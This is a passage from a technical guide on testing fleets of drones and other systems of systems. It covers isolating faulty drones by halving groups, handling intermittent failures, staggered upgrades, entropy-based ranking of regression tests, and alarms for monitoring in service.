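| Passes | Passes | Passes | Three drones from different groups, or a failure that needs more than eight drones |

In the first case, the testers keep all of B and halve A twice, which identifies the drone in A. They then keep that drone and halve B twice. The whole search takes at most seven trials. No pass-or-fail plan can guarantee fewer, because six results have only 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns and there are 66 pairs. The worst case uses 40 drones in all, or 1,000 units, so the testers should try to reproduce the failure in simulation before they start.

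A queue that forms only when twelve drones send requests will never appear with eight. When testers remove real drones, they can replace them with simulated ones to keep the scheduler's load the same. If a failure that stopped when the real drones were removed returns with the simulated ones, the number of drones was the likely cause. If the testers suspect that some combination of three drones causes the failure, they can divide the twelve into four groups of three and run four trials, leaving out a different group each time. Any three drones will then fly together in at least one trial.

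Drones of the same design also differ in their tasks. If drones 3 and 9 collide near the east pier, the cause may be their routes rather than the drones themselves. Testers can find out in one flight by swapping those routes with the routes of two other drones. If the other two then collide at the pier, the testers should divide the routes, rather than the drones, into groups.

### Failures that come and go

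A single passing flight shows that a group doesn't contain the cause of a failure only if the failure happens every time the cause is present. If the failure happens in 30% of flights where the cause is present, the testers need nine passes in a row to rule out the group with 95% confidence, as with the covering array.

In the single-drone case, they can alternate between the two halves until one fails. This takes about six flights per halving, or roughly 25 for the whole search instead of four. It is no slower on average than flying one half up to nine times, and it never clears the half with the faulty drone by mistake. With pairs, they have to rely on passed flights as well as failures. Clearing two of the three combinations takes 18 flights with eight drones each, which costs 3,600 units and exceeds the owner's budget.

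Making the failure more frequent is usually better. If longer radio delays raise its rate from 30% to 90%, two passing runs are enough to clear a group, with a 1% chance of wrongly clearing it. The testers need to check that the logs show the same sequence of events as before, because the extra delay may have caused a different failure.

Learned components make intermittent failures more likely. Two flights that look identical to a tester can give the detector slightly different images, and the Department of Defense points out that testers may be unable to reproduce the model's inputs exactly. If the drone saved its images, testers can replay them on the bench, where a detector that always gives the same answer to the same image will repeat any mistake it made in flight. If the replay shows no mistake, the testers should look at timing and at what the other parts did with the detector's output.

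### When the members keep changing

The owner can freeze twelve drones for a trial, but in many ensembles nobody has the authority to freeze every member. *Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation Challenges* (Dahmann, Rebovich and colleagues, 2010) describes military ensembles that have a manager and goals of their own, while each member keeps its own owner, budget and schedule. The paper draws on the experience of practising engineers rather than on experiments, but its account of upgrades still fits mixed fleets.

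Owners of member systems test their own upgrades, expect to release them when those tests pass, and don't want to wait for the other members. They are even less willing to withdraw an upgrade because a trial of the whole ensemble found a problem that their own tests did not. Requirements make this worse, because it is fairly easy to write down what each member must change and much harder to specify what all the changes together should achieve.

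Suppose four owners each release an upgrade every 13 weeks, with the four schedules evenly staggered. The ensemble then changes about every three weeks. If a full trial takes eight weeks to plan, run and analyse, its report describes an ensemble that has since changed two or three times.

One remedy is a "bus stop" schedule, with fixed dates for joint delivery, perhaps every three months. An owner who misses one date delivers at the next. The four owners still make 16 upgrades a year, but testers have only four new ensembles to test, and can repeat a standard set of tests on each. A late upgrade can still cause problems if another member's upgrade depends on it. Where safety depends on several upgrades together, Dahmann and colleagues accept that large parts of the ensemble, or all of it, may need a joint test before any of the upgrades is released.

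Testers can also run ensemble tests during a session already booked for one member. In the US missile defence system, testers added whole-system events to trials scheduled for individual members. This takes a lot of coordination but avoids having to assemble everyone again. If the maker of the fleet's drones plans a week of flights with a new flight controller, the owner could ask to connect the real scheduler for one afternoon.

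When a joint test finds a problem, the manager may be able to postpone one upgrade and let the others go ahead. If the owner of that upgrade refuses, the manager can at least tell users what the ensemble can and cannot do. The US Navy reported its battle group assessments this way, as capabilities and limitations rather than a pass or a failure.

A phased release also mixes old and new software. If the fleet's owner updates two of the twelve drones, the fleet has 45 pairs of old drones, 20 mixed pairs and only one new pair. A month without problems provides plenty of evidence that old and new drones work together, but very little about how a fleet of new ones would perform. Increasing the number of updated drones to six gives 15 new pairs. The Department of Defense favours phased releases, but it considers compatibility between versions crucial and warns that some AI-enabled systems may have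 to be trained together.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

Repeating every test after every change is rarely affordable. Interface contracts show where to begin:

1. Find every contract that includes the changed part, either in an assumption or in a guarantee.
2. Repeat the tests of that part's own guarantees.
3. If a guarantee has become weaker, recalculate the margin and repeat the tests of any part that relied on it.
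4. Add tests for anything that shares a computer, radio channel or operator with the changed part, whether or not a contract mentions it.

Comparing averages is not enough when a detector has been retrained. Suppose the old version missed 12 of 1,000 test cables and the new one misses 10, including eight that the old one found. The average has improved, but the drone has become worse at detecting those eight. If all eight are thin wires against a bright sky, the owner should fly the drone near such wires again before the release. The guidebook calls for repeat tests of both worst-case and average performance when a system keeps learning.

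If the list is still too long, the owner can rank it. In *Mathematical Modeling for Risk-based System Testing*, Pfeiffer, Kanevsky and Housel (2009) propose running the test that is expected to reduce uncertainty the most per unit of cost. They calculate each part's entropy H from the probability that the part is faulty, with the same formula that Seif and colleagues used for requirements.

Suppose an update to the drone's camera software has a 20% chance of making the brake command late, so the entropy H is 0.72 bits. A bench test costs 3 units and detects the fault 90% of the time. The test has an 18% chance of failing, which would confirm the fault and reduce H to 0. It has an 82% chance of passing, which would lower the probability of a fault to 2.4% and H to 0.17 bits. The expected H after the test is therefore 0.82 × 0.17 = 0.14 bits. Using unrounded values, the test reduces H by an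 expected 0.59 bits, or 0.20 bits per unit of cost.

| Possible fault after the update | Chance of fault | Test and price | Chance of exposing it | Bits | Bits per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler misreads a message | 5% | Detailed simulation, 1 | 90% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brake command is late | 20% | Bench, 3 | 90% | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Images blur in gusts | 30% | One flight, 10 | 70% | 0.48 | 0.05 |

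The simulation comes first because it costs little, although the fault it checks for is the least likely. Even if a fleet trial settled all three questions, it would yield 1.89 bits of information for 300 units, or only about 0.006 bits per unit.

The evidence for this rule comes only from simulations. In one set of experiments, Pfeiffer and colleagues invented systems with 30 parts and 60 tests, where each test covered two to five parts, and planted one fault. Choosing the best next test reduced uncertainty faster than choosing at random, and after about 40 tests there was little left to gain. *Mathematical Modeling for Optimal System Testing under Fixed-Cost Constraint* (Pfeiffer, Kanevsky and Housel, 2009) compared the rule with looking two tests ahead, on systems with 40 parts and 100 tests. The average certainty about each part was almost the same for the first 25 or so tests, and looking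 ahead took about four times as much computing.

All tests in that comparison had the same price, so it is weak evidence of how well the rule handles cost. The paper shows how the rule can go wrong with a fixed budget. In its example, three tests cost 3, 4 and 5 units and are expected to return 3, 4 and 6 units of information, and the budget is 7. An owner following the rule buys the 5-unit test and has too little left for another. The other two tests together cost 7 and return 7. (The paper gives the return on the rule's choice as 5, but its own figures give 6.) An owner with a short list of tests can avoid this problem by comparing whole sets of them.

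A more serious limitation for an ensemble is that the model places every fault inside a single part. It can't represent two parts that work alone but fail together, so the fleet trial will nearly always rank last. The owner can cover the interactions that someone has thought of by listing each contract between parts as if it were a part, with its own chance of being broken. For the others, the owner needs a full trial at fixed intervals, wherever it ranks. The entropy also doesn't measure consequences, so testing for a late brake command should come before testing for a misread message if the scores are this close.

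Software could do such planning. One early project was PATFrame, the Prescriptive Adaptive Test Framework for manned and unmanned autonomous systems, a collaboration between MIT, the University of Southern California, the University of Texas at Arlington and Softstar Systems. Dahmann and colleagues cite a March 2010 presentation about it but give no results from its use. An owner can check any such tool on past projects by having it rank the old tests without seeing their results. The tests that revealed failures should come near the top more often than they do in a random order or an experienced tester's list.

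### Evidence from service

Daily operation soon produces more exposure than the trials did. At 400 hand-overs a day, 20 working days without a failure show that fewer than 0.04% of hand-overs fail, compared with 0.75% after one trial day. This again assumes that hand-overs are independent and that nobody changed the fleet during the month. If no radio outage occurred, the result provides no evidence about performance during one.

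Near misses give earlier warning. Suppose one order in 1,000 normally takes more than 2 seconds to arrive. On a day with 400 orders, three or more should be late by chance less than 1% of the time. If an update makes late orders ten times as common, at least three will be late on 76% of such days. An alarm set at three late orders a day would therefore usually detect the change on the first day, with about one false alarm every six months. If delays come in bursts, false alarms will be more frequent, and the owner should count bursts instead of orders.

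The alarm is useful only if someone has decided how to respond to it. The Department of Defense recommends setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention, and keeping test teams, tools and facilities that a project would normally cut after delivery. Where a contractor develops the system, the contract must give government testers access to the data and a role in the tests. A budget that ends with the last fleet trial omits these costs. Dahmann and colleagues would also place one of the ensemble's engineers with the people who operate it, since logs may not record that operators have started to ignore a warning.

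Richard and colleagues, writing about AI agents in military command, recommend expiry conditions for evidence and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. The results of a vehicle fleet trial could also expire when any part named in a contract changes, when the fleet grows beyond twelve, or when the drones start work on a new kind of structure. The size condition is easy to overlook because the fleet can exceed it without any change to the software. At Waymo, a limit on fleet size could have prompted a new test of the request queue before the San Francisco blackout.
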